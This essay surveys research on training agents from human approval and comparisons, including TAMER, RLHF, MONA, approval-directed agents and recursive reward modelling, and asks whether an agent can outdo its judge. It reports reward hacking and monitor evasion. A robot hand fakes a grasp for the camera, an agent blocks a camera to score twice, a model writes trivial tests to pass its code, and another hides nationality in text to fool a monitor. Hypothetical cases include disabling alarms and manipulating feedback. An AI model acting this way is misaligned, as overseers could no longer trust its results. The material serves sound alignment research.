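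There were exceptions in both directions. The Q\*bert agent trained on human feedback never learned to finish the first level. On Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the true score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. A different algorithm trained on the score did about as well as the agent with human feedback, which suggests that the feedback made up for the first algorithm's weak exploration.

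The results with human feedback come from one training run per task, while the others are averages over three or five runs, so small differences mean little. One of the researchers also supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The experiments compare agents with each other and don't measure how well the raters could play, so they can't show how often an agent surpassed its rater.

It was important to keep collecting comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless rallies. T-REX's learned reward also favoured long games on Pong. The comparisons were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one game cost about $25.

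### Why judging might be easier than doing

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) build a research programme on the stated assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean requiring less work or fewer insights, or it could have its technical meaning from the theory of computation, the source of their main argument.

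Suppose the parcel robot must start at one of 20 customers, visit each of the others once and return to the first, but only some pairs of customers have a street between them. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible rounds. No known method avoids an enormous search in the worst cases, yet anyone can check a proposed round by looking up 20 streets. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and the class of problems that are quick to solve P. Most believe that the two classes differ. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone who can check solutions can also find one by trying candidates until one passes, so the difference between the two abilities is the time the search takes. In reinforcement learning, the machine spends that time, as in the 70 hours of hopping.

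The analogy shows only that a person could check whether a round is possible or which of two rounds is shorter, not that they could confirm that no shorter round exists. The check in the example is also exact. When a person judges by impression instead, choosing the better-looking attempt raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee it. And the helicopter pilot's difficulty is mostly one of reflexes and coordination, which the theory of computation doesn't cover. The argument in that case depends on the simpler fact that a person can watch a flight without having to control the helicopter.

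Leike and colleagues also argue that judging results could take a machine further than other kinds of teaching, because the person can let the machine work out which actions lead to success. The argument depends on three things, one of which is that the clip shows the result. If it doesn't, this advantage disappears.

### What the judge needs

The person judging has to be able to see the result. A backflip qualifies because the robot either lands upright or falls over. Bowling also qualifies, since Warnell and colleagues' trainers could watch the pins fall.

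Shopping advice doesn't meet it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people question a chatbot about products, decide whether to buy one, and rate the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. One chatbot had learned from ratings given before the outcome was known, the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. (In training, a language model played the customer.)

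| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally on the five-point scale before they knew the outcome. They easily recognised a bad purchase afterwards, so they had the right standard and had lacked only the facts. They learned the outcome after a few minutes, but the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, an example from Leike and colleagues, could take years to appear. Anyone rating that plan today has to predict what the gene will do, which may be as hard as designing it.

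The attempt also has to be short enough to take in, but long enough to make sense. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result, and with very short clips raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Christiano and colleagues suspect that human feedback went wrong on Q\*bert because short clips of the game can be confusing.

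Novels, by contrast, are slow to judge. Leike and colleagues note that a person would have to read the whole book. If reading one takes eight hours, 900 comparisons between two novels would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Comparing single pages would be quick, but a person can't tell from one page whether the plot is coherent.

Finally, the person must already have a standard to judge by. Most people know what a backflip looks like, but in the benchmark tasks the researchers supplied much of the standard. They told contractors to judge Hopper first by how far its centre moved to the right and then by its height, and asked Atari raters to play each game for five minutes before judging. Those results show that people can apply a standard reliably, which is easier than having one of their own.

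*ChartJudgeBench* (2026) shows how much a clear standard can help people judge. Non-experts' verdicts on charts drawn by AI models matched the expert labels 95.56% of the time when the task was to decide whether a chart reproduced another one, but only 64.77% of the time when it was to compare charts for visual style. The study attributes some of the disagreement to tired participants who overlooked small flaws. The standard may not explain the whole difference, because the first task required a yes-or-no verdict and the second a comparison.

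Experts can lack a shared standard too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussing their disagreements in pairs and keeping only confident judgements raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in score raised it to 77%. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, others from different views of whether a technique would work. The proposed research had no results yet, so the proposals also fail the requirement of a visible result.

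Judging well can itself be a skill. According to *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*, a review, four experienced gymnastics judges made about 12 errors each and three less experienced ones made about 21, though with seven judges the difference could be due to chance. In a later study of 35 judges watching vaults, those with higher judging licences did better. A layperson can see that a gymnast fell but may not be able to tell which of two good vaults is better, so an agent that learns from the layperson's judgments will stop improving once its vaults are about that good.

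### Experiments on the gap since 2025

Researchers often call the difference between the ability to judge a task and the ability to do it the *generation–verification gap*, but the term has more than one meaning. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of questions for which a language model produces a correct answer among several tries but the selection method picks a wrong one. If a correct answer appears for 90% of the questions and the method picks one for 70%, the gap is 20 points. A large gap in this sense means that judging is weaker than generation.

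Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) use the more common meaning in *The Future of Facts*, that a model verifies answers better than it produces them. They taught eight language models invented facts and tested the models throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and at some stages they recognised correct answers well above chance while producing almost none. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Such a judge has an outdated standard and can't tell which answer is better.

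Other results suggest that judging is not always much easier than doing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and MATH. Without the correct answer for comparison, checking an answer was almost as hard as producing one, and smaller models were worse at checking. A checker without the correct answer presumably has to solve the problem. Leike and colleagues had made a similar exception for yes-or-no questions, because only someone who knows the correct answer can judge a reply that comes without an explanation.

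The ability to judge a task can even lag behind the ability to do it. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose 415 experiments and rank them before anyone knew the outcomes. Model auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the experiment the model had written first. The auditors were models themselves, so the result also depends on their judgement.

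In robotics, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, compared training a robot's policy further with using the same data to train a verifier, which scores how well a proposed movement fits the instruction. Letting the verifier choose among the policy's proposals gave gains of 22% on familiar simulated tasks, 13% on unfamiliar ones and 45% in experiments with real robots. Like learned approval, the verifier scores actions before their results appear. But it learned from recordings of successful robots, so the experiment measures a machine's ability to judge rather than a person's.

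*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested how much preferences add to demonstrations. On four real tasks, including folding shorts and putting toast on a plate, a robot that imitated demonstrations succeeded 31% of the time. Learning from one overall preference between attempts gave 33% or 34%, no clear improvement. Learning from separate preferences for named qualities raised success to 75%. An overall preference may not show which quality decided it, so asking about each one gives the robot more of what the judge knows.

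The closest modern counterpart to Knox and Stone's helicopter is a 220-gram drone that Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained in simulation from comparisons in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. The real drone then flew continuous loops and a vertical figure of eight. A carefully written reward agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, which is good evidence that people can recognise something in these manoeuvres that experts struggle to write down. When scored by that reward, the new method achieved 88.4% of the performance of training on the reward directly, compared with 55.2% for an older method that also learns from comparisons. Because the reward is a poor guide to human judgement, these two figures are a better measure of how efficiently the methods learn than of how good the flying looks.

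### Surpassing a teacher who never performed

When nobody can demonstrate a task, most ways of measuring success against the teacher stop working. There is no average or best demonstration to beat. The teacher's own performance is too low a standard, because the person could not have made Hopper flip at all and even a clumsy first backflip surpasses that. Nobody has defined an optimal backflip either. The remaining standard is the best behaviour the teacher would recognise, and only the teacher can judge whether the robot has reached it.

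A backflip that looks right therefore shows that the agent could maximise the reward it learned, and that the judge's 900 choices were consistent enough to describe a backflip. It can't show that the flip meets any standard the judge doesn't have, because the judge's choices shaped the flip and people like the judge then assessed the video. OpenAI acknowledges that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. A panel of gymnastics coaches who had no part in the training would be a better test.

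Language models have made the judge's influence easier to see. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters who were told to ensure that summaries were accurate preferred sentences copied from the original, so the model learned to copy. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, so the model surpassed human writers by the raters' standard. But the raters also liked longer summaries, and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. When OpenAI controlled for length, the raters' preference for the model's summaries shrank.

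A person comparing clips of Hopper's simulated backflip could not see some of what matters, such as the strain on the joints, and so could not tell whether a real leg would have survived the landing. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) later reported the first front flip by a real one-legged robot. The researchers used a hand-written reward, modelled the motors' limits and penalised heavy loads on the transmission.

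## How far a trainer's judgement limits an agent that seeks approval

A person who can't see the strain on a robot's joints has no reason to rate a gentle landing above a damaging one. An agent that acts on that person's approval will learn to land gently only by luck. Knox and Stone expected a limit of this kind for TAMER, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. The agent takes the action that it predicts the trainer will rate highest.
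2. Its predictions are accurate.
3. The trainer's ratings reflect only what the trainer can recognise as good.

If all three premises hold, the agent never prefers a better action that the trainer rates lower. This conclusion concerns single choices between actions. The premises leave open whether the agent can do the task better than its trainer, because none of them concerns how well the trainer does it.

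### Where the premises give way

An agent that explores does not always take the action with the highest predicted rating, so it will sometimes try one that its trainer undervalues. The benefit lasts only if the trainer notices the good result and rates the action higher next time. A designer can also base the final choice on something other than approval. For example, the trainer could judge only whether a route is safe, giving every safe route the same rating, and the robot could then pick the fastest of them by its own clock.

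The agent's predictions of the trainer's ratings are never perfectly accurate either. Some errors help, because an agent that learns what the trainer usually thinks can filter out occasional wrong key presses, much as the chess models filtered out blunders. Others do harm. An agent that compares a thousand possible actions will tend to choose one whose rating it has overestimated, and may do worse than it would by following the trainer's actual judgement. Neither kind of error reliably lets the agent avoid a mistake that the trainer makes consistently.

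The bowling and shopping experiments showed that what a trainer can recognise as good depends on what they see and when they see it. The argument that a trainer's judgement limits the agent is therefore strongest when the trainer has to rate each action before its effects appear.

### What accurate ratings guarantee

Even then, an agent can outperform its trainer. The exact condition follows from the *performance difference lemma*, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Let $\pi_T$ be the policy the trainer would follow if they did the task themselves, and $\pi_A$ the agent's policy. The advantage $A_T(s,a)$ is measured against the trainer's policy. The difference between the two policies' expected returns is

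$$J(\pi_A) - J(\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_T(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

We can prove this by adding up the advantages of all the steps. Each step's advantage is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state, where both values assume that the trainer takes over. In the sum, every state's value except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves the agent's return minus the return the trainer would have got from the same start.

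Suppose a delivery round involves 20 decisions. At 12 of them, the trainer approves an action worth 1 point more than the one they would have taken. At 5 they mistakenly approve an action worth 1 point less, and at the other 3 the approved action is worth the same. With γ = 1, the agent beats the trainer by 12 − 5 = 7 points, even though the trainer approved a worse action at a quarter of the decisions. To beat the trainer, the agent only needs the approved actions to have a positive advantage on average.

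That average covers the states the agent reaches, which the trainer may not know. A trainer who judges well on familiar streets may judge badly once the robot's better choices take it somewhere new.

In *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a special case. The agents they study maximise an immediate score, part of which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. If that score equals the action value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. This is because the value of following the expert's policy is an average over the actions the expert might take, so in every state the highest-valued action is worth at least as much. If the score instead equals the action value under the best possible policy, the agent is optimal.

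One round of accurate rating may not be enough to find the best route. Suppose builders have closed the courtyard, so the robot can take either the street, which has a return of 2, or an alley that ends in a gate. The customer's door is just behind the gate, so the alley route has a return of −1 + 5 = 4. But whenever the trainer ends up in the alley, they turn back and take the street, for a total of −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. An accurate rating based on how the trainer would continue gives the alley 0, which is less than the street's 2, so the robot keeps to the street.

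If the robot wanders into the alley anyway, the trainer can rate the gate at 5 and turning back at −1 + 2 = 1, after which the robot would use the gate. The trainer then has to rate the alley again, based on what the robot would now do there, and gives it 4. The robot takes the alley and doubles its return. Repeating this for each improved policy amounts to *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm that reaches the optimal policy in any task with a finite number of states and actions. This process requires accurate ratings of every action in every state, including states the robot would not normally visit. The trainer also has to predict how the robot would continue, which the dog experiments suggest people partly do.

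An agent can still outperform its trainer when the ratings contain small errors. Suppose each rating is within e of the action's value under the trainer's policy. The highest-rated action is then at most 2e worse than the best one, because the trainer may overrate the chosen action by e and underrate the best by e. The agent is therefore certain to beat the trainer if the trainer's usual actions are, on average, more than 2e worse than the best ones. For example, if the trainer falls short by 0.5 per move, the agent gains at least 0.1 per move when errors are no larger than 0.2, but could do worse than the trainer when they reach 0.3. An agent can thus easily surpass a trainer who performs poorly but judges well, but may do worse than one who performs excellently and has only fair judgement.

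A trainer can rate actions accurately and still perform badly. They may fumble the controls, have too little time to think, or not consider the courtyard, which is better than their usual route, until they see the robot turn into it. The guarantee is useful in such cases. It is much less useful when the trainer performs badly because of a false belief, since the same belief will usually distort the ratings, as it did with the blocked lane.

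### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, who later led the work on Hopper's backflip, proposed in 2014 building advanced AI systems that seek approval instead of pursuing goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a version of the proposal, describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

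Christiano accepts that the trainer, Hugh, limits how well the agent, Arthur, can do. He writes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

This limit is set by how well Hugh can judge with plenty of time, so it is less strict than it looks. Someone who plays a whole game of chess in ten minutes might spend hours rating one move. Christiano also suggests that Hugh could rate the small decisions inside Arthur's reasoning, such as which line of play to examine next, and let that search determine the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions each second and Hugh would endorse each one, Christiano expects the whole system to be much smarter than Hugh. It might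 then play a move that Hugh would have rejected at first sight.

Hugh's ratings also have to allow for Arthur's uncertainty. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could instead keep 1 for the best action but give −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for avoiding a safe one. The expected rating for driving across is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and for staying off it is about 0.9, so Arthur stays off. Hugh's first ratings correctly identified the best action in each case, but didn't reflect how much worse the other action was.

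Christiano argues that approval-directed agents fail more gracefully than agents with goals. If the trainer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, and people will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because anyone who found it would try to correct it. If an approval-directed agent turns out to be smarter than its trainer expected, the only harm is that some of its intelligence goes unused. But Christiano also mentions a less graceful failure, in which the trainer would give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and the agent finds and takes it.

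### A grasp that only looked real

OpenAI's 2017 article on the backflip experiments describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's judgements of what they saw on a screen. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The people knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't judge depth from the picture.

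The ceiling argument is about good actions that the trainer underrates. With the hand, people made the opposite error and overrated a useless action, so a trainer's judgement doesn't set a lower limit on performance either. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a hand that moves at random appears to grasp the object once in 50 attempts and really grasps it once in 1,000. Training will usually find the false grasp first, and if people rate it as highly as a real one, the hand gets no extra reward for learning to grasp the object.

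The hand learned from people's comparisons, so it is an example of learned reward. An agent trained on approval would have had the same weakness, because a trainer watching the same screen would have pressed the key that means "good".

### Limiting an agent to plans people understand

Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid world where a similar trick takes several steps. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole and earns a point when it does. A camera pointed at the hole ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box first, and can then push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

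MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) prevents this by making the agent myopic, so all foresight has to come from the overseer. Moving a box in front of the camera earns no points by itself, and an overseer who sees no use in it won't approve of it, so the agent has no reason to do it. In the grid world, the myopic agent pushed one box into the hole as intended. The approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, so this test doesn't show how the agent would do with a human overseer. However, agents still did fairly well when the researchers added moderate noise to the approval.

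In one of two further experiments with language models, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. It earned a higher score in training than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests, although both models had received the same ratings. The experiment is somewhat artificial because the researchers had first told the model to write bad code, so that training had something to improve.

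In the other experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, where a monitor didn't detect it. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality.

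When the researchers based approval on results, the model that wrote the summaries again learned to hide the nationality in their tone, even though its training was myopic. The researchers had passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and rated the summary by how good the decision was.

Showing people the results of an action can raise the judgement ceiling, because they can then approve of things they could not have predicted. This helped both the bowling trainers and the shoppers. But it also lets an agent earn approval for results that only look good. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the shopping method, but for future systems that surpass people, they prefer to keep results out of the ratings.

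In the second game of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later how good it was. MONA's developers acknowledge that their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to find, because no overseer would have approved of it. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step, for example by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. In 2025, its developers advised against using it for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead. Designers can compromise by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead, but in the grid world longer planning also made the camera trick more common.

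### How much performance the limit costs

Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, have debated online how much dependence on people would weaken approval-directed systems. In one discussion, Dai suspected that it would leave them seriously weaker than their competitors in at least one important area. Christiano saw no reason to expect a serious disadvantage compared with reinforcement learning, and thought human oversight might add less than 1% to the cost of running an approval-directed system.

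In another exchange, Dai and Christiano discussed what an overseer should do about an action whose purpose the overseer can't follow. Dai suggested giving it a low rating. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, but designers could strengthen the overseer later. Christiano replied that some actions have good consequences for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent that has to avoid them loses the benefit, and by the time the overseer is strong enough to understand them, a stronger agent will have found others that are even harder to explain. He has illustrated the same choice with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with physics nobody can follow. People can build it and see what happens, or refuse and give up a large range of useful designs.

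Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just observe that an action works. Christiano answered that the agent might know why it only seemed to work. For example, an AI that earns approval whenever its owner's computer network shows no sign of an attack could either stop attacks or disable whatever would detect them. Dai objected that people who make their own decisions run the same risk, since someone could easily adopt a security measure that happens to keep their own alarm from detecting attacks.

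Dai is right that the risk exists without any AI, but it grows with the number of options tried. A network manager tests a handful of measures and understands why most of them work. Training may test millions and keep the one with the best rating, so it is far more likely to find one that fools the alarm. Christiano conceded in this discussion that approval-directed agents are not competitive by default. For them to be competitive, the overseer would need access to what the agent knows.

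### The case against judging in advance

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) consider the ceiling a reason to stop relying on this kind of approval. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They call an expert's rating *prejudgement* if the expert gives it without seeing the action's consequences, such as an opinion on a proposed experiment. They write that prejudgement usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because an agent can't discover strategies that the rater underappreciates. *The Shape of the Ask* reports that, in an April 2026 interview with WIRED, Silver repeated his broader view that dependence on human data limits language models.

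Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from *grounded* rewards, which measure what an action does in the world. A health assistant could use its owner's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor could use exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty. That report should improve an assistant's recipes more than an expert's opinion of the recipe would. By this standard, a bowling trainer who waits for the pins to fall gives grounded feedback. The Deep TAMER result is therefore consistent with Silver and Sutton's claim, even though the agents surpassed their trainers by learning from human approval.

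Their main evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. A human rater's judgement could not have limited either system, because the rules of the game or the proof checker determined whether it had succeeded.

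These examples support the claim that an agent can't rely on approval to find a strategy its rater underappreciates. But Silver and Sutton also write that methods based on human feedback prevent agents from going beyond existing human knowledge, which is too strong. By the performance difference lemma, an agent can outperform its trainer even if the trainer rates every action in advance, as long as the ratings are accurate enough. A mathematician can also recognise a new result by reading its proof, because whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on what happens later.

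Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that reinforcement learning will probably lead to far more capable systems, but argues that an agent can exploit a grounded reward too. If a fitness assistant's reward depends on its owner's step count, it could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If a tutor's reward is an exam result, it could bribe the examiner. Silver and Sutton propose using the owner's satisfaction to gradually correct which measurements are rewarded, so that a little human feedback guides a lot of learning, though they don't promise perfect results. Byrnes replies that every combination of the available measurements may lead to dangerous behaviour, and that a sufficiently capable agent could manipulate the owner's feedback or prevent the correction.

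Go and formal mathematics avoid this problem because their rules define success exactly. As Farquhar and colleagues point out about the 37th move, a Go strategy that wins is good even if nobody understands it. When success is measured imperfectly, a strategy that nobody understands may be a brilliant discovery or a way of exploiting the measurement, and people may be unable to tell which. Someone also has to decide what a grounded reward should measure. If that person believes that fitness is just a low heart rate, they will get an assistant that lowers heart rates, so their judgement still limits the result.

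Byrnes observes that MONA's designers and Silver and Sutton describe the same kind of strategy in similar terms but disagree about whether to want it. He thinks plans that people can't understand are good for an agent's capabilities and bad for safety. He finds MONA too limiting and thinks the most capable systems will probably need long-term goals, but he regards that as bad news. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether designers should remove the limit set by a trainer's judgement before they have a reliable way to check the plans it would have ruled out.

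### Whether learning a reward avoids the limit

An agent that learns a reward from ranked attempts doesn't need approval for its individual moves. It can take a route the ranker would have rejected at first, as long as the ranker recognises that the result is better.

Judging whole attempts can also reduce the harm from a trainer's errors in long tasks. If a trainer rates each of 50 moves with an error of up to 0.1 points, the agent may lose up to 0.2 points per move, or 10 points in all. If a ranker instead misjudges each attempt's total return by up to 2 points, the attempt ranked first can be at most 4 points worse than the best of those ranked. These are worst cases, and errors on single moves often cancel out. With a ranking, the agent must also work out which moves made one attempt better than another.

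But a ranker who misjudges whole attempts passes the mistake on to the learned reward. T-REX's results with imperfect rankings showed that random mistakes do limited damage. A consistent mistake is worse, because the agent may extrapolate it. Suppose a person ranks delivery rounds by how quickly the parcels reach the doorstep, and never finds out that some of the contents are broken. The learned reward will favour speed and give no weight to care. A robot that maximises it may handle parcels more roughly than in any of the rounds the person ranked, because rough handling saves time and doesn't lower its reward. A robot that acts on the same person's approval would probably not become so rough, because even someone who never opens the parcels would press the key for bad on seeing the robot throw one over a fence.

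## Improving the judgement that an agent learns from

More rankings from the same person would not teach the parcel robot to stop breaking things. Either the robot needs evidence from another source, such as a count of complaints, or the person needs help noticing the damage.

### Letting a measured reward decide in the end

In Knox and Stone's early experiments, TAMER agents learned quickly and then stopped improving, while many reinforcement learning programs started badly but ended up performing better than TAMER. Knox and Stone attributed this to differences between the two training signals. Each keypress from a trainer carries a lot of information about an action, but trainers make mistakes. A measured reward, such as −1 for every moment before a simulated car reaches a hilltop, can't be mistaken because it defines success, but it gives little information about any single action. In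 *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone used trainers' approval to speed up learning from a measured reward, and called the combination TAMER+RL.

A person first trains a TAMER agent, which leaves behind a fixed prediction of approval, $\hat{H}(s,a)$. A second agent then learns action values $Q(s,a)$ from the measured reward with Sarsa. Of eight ways to let the prediction influence the second agent, the most effective added it to the action values only when the agent chose what to do:

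$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + w\,\hat{H}(s,a) \right]$$

The weight w falls by 2% after each attempt. After 100 attempts it is at 13% of its starting value, and after 500 it is practically zero.

Suppose the trainer who thinks the lane is blocked has left predictions of +1 for the main road and −1 for the lane, and w starts at 10. With practice, the robot learns that the main road is worth 3 deliveries an hour and the lane 5. Its totals are then 3 + w for the main road and 5 − w for the lane, so it switches to the lane once w drops below 1, after 114 attempts. The trainer's false belief delays the robot but doesn't limit it permanently, provided the robot sometimes tries the lane at random and so can learn what it is worth.

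Knox and Stone tested the eight methods on Mountain Car with predictions from two trainers, one typical and one the best of 19. With either trainer's predictions, several methods ended up better than both the TAMER agent and Sarsa alone. Sarsa still hadn't caught up with most of them after 1,000 attempts, twice as many as they had needed. Only two methods beat the best trainer's TAMER agent over the whole run, because that agent drove well from the start.

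One of the methods used predicted approval to score states instead of actions, and it had little effect. Knox and Stone infer that approval mostly shows which action is better in a given state, not which states are better to be in. This fits the later evidence that approval resembles an advantage.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the four best methods and added a second task, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it:

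| Method | What predicted approval affects | Mountain Car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing (the formula above) | Choice of action | Beat TAMER and Sarsa, both overall and at the end | The same |
| Control sharing (the TAMER agent sometimes chooses) | Choice of action | Beat both, overall and at the end | The same |
| Adding approval to action values throughout | Choice of action and learning | Beat Sarsa throughout, TAMER only at the end | Beat both, but by less |
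| Adding approval to the reward | Learning | Beat Sarsa throughout, TAMER only at the end | No significant effect |

Researchers most often suggest the method in the last row. It probably does worse because it changes what the agent learns about the task. The first two methods base the agent's action values only on the measured reward, so those values can show that the trainer was wrong.

Knox and Stone also built a version that lets the trainer step in while the agent is learning from the measured reward. The influence of approval grows in situations similar to those the trainer has recently commented on, and fades when the trainer stops. These agents did better than Sarsa alone on both tasks. However, each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the researchers was the trainer.

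TAMER+RL needs a measured reward, and the result can be no better than the choice of what to measure. The choice is simple in Mountain Car, where only the time to the hilltop matters. But if a parcel robot's measured reward counted only deliveries per hour, a trainer who punished rough handling would make it gentle at first, and it would become rougher as the trainer's influence faded. The method removes the protection of the trainer's judgement along with its limits. Byrnes's objection to grounded rewards, that an agent can exploit whatever the designer chose to measure, applies here too.

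### Giving the judge help

If nobody can measure what matters, the alternative is to help people judge it. Leike and colleagues call their version *recursive reward modelling*. A person first trains simple agents on tasks the person can judge alone. Those agents then help the person judge a harder task. The assisted judgements are used to train the next agent, which can help with a still harder task.

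In the parcel example, the first agent could learn to inspect a parcel's contents from a camera image. The person would train it by opening a few hundred boxes, then rank delivery rounds using a damage report for each. Leike and colleagues give the example of evaluating a novel, where one helper summarises the plot while others check the grammar or look for contradictions. If reading the helpers' reports took 20 minutes per novel instead of the eight hours needed to read the book, 900 comparisons between two novels would take 600 hours instead of 14,400.

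Christiano suggested something similar for approval-directed agents, in which Hugh consults an earlier version of Arthur before rating a later one. The earlier version knows less than the one it helps Hugh judge, so no version can be too far ahead of the one before it.

The scheme assumes that the helpers' tasks are easier to judge than the original task, and that errors don't build up. Suppose faults must pass through three layers of helpers to reach the person, and each layer reports 90% of the faults it receives. The person then hears about 0.9³ ≈ 73% of them. Worse, the agent in training will tend towards the faults that the helpers miss, because it isn't penalised for them.

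#### Tests with people

Two experiments from 2024 show that helping human judges can work when researchers know the right answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

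Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about a story they could not read. Two language models that had the text argued for opposite answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after following a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters knew something the judges didn't, as an advanced agent would, but the answers were in a text that the debaters could quote.

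#### Judging research proposals

Much of AI safety research has no such answer to look up. *TASTE* (August 2026) also tested whether AI models could predict safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. Baig and colleagues had a language model write the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher's preference was confident and clear.

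The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would match 77%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models' scores were indistinguishable from it.

Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests that some of its errors came from too little reasoning. Other errors look more like consistent biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

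When Baig and colleagues gave the models examples of the researchers' past preferences, the models often just looked up which techniques a particular researcher liked. A helper that did the same would only repeat the judge's own opinions.

TASTE has limits as a test of assistance. Its labels are opinions about research that nobody has carried out, so a model that disagrees with a label may be right. It also tests models as replacements for human judges, not as helpers. A model that can't tell which of two proposals is better might still point out that one relies on a data set that doesn't exist. The results are still discouraging for recursive reward modelling, because the person depends more on helpers for this kind of judgement as tasks get harder.

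### Asking for foresight but optimising one step at a time

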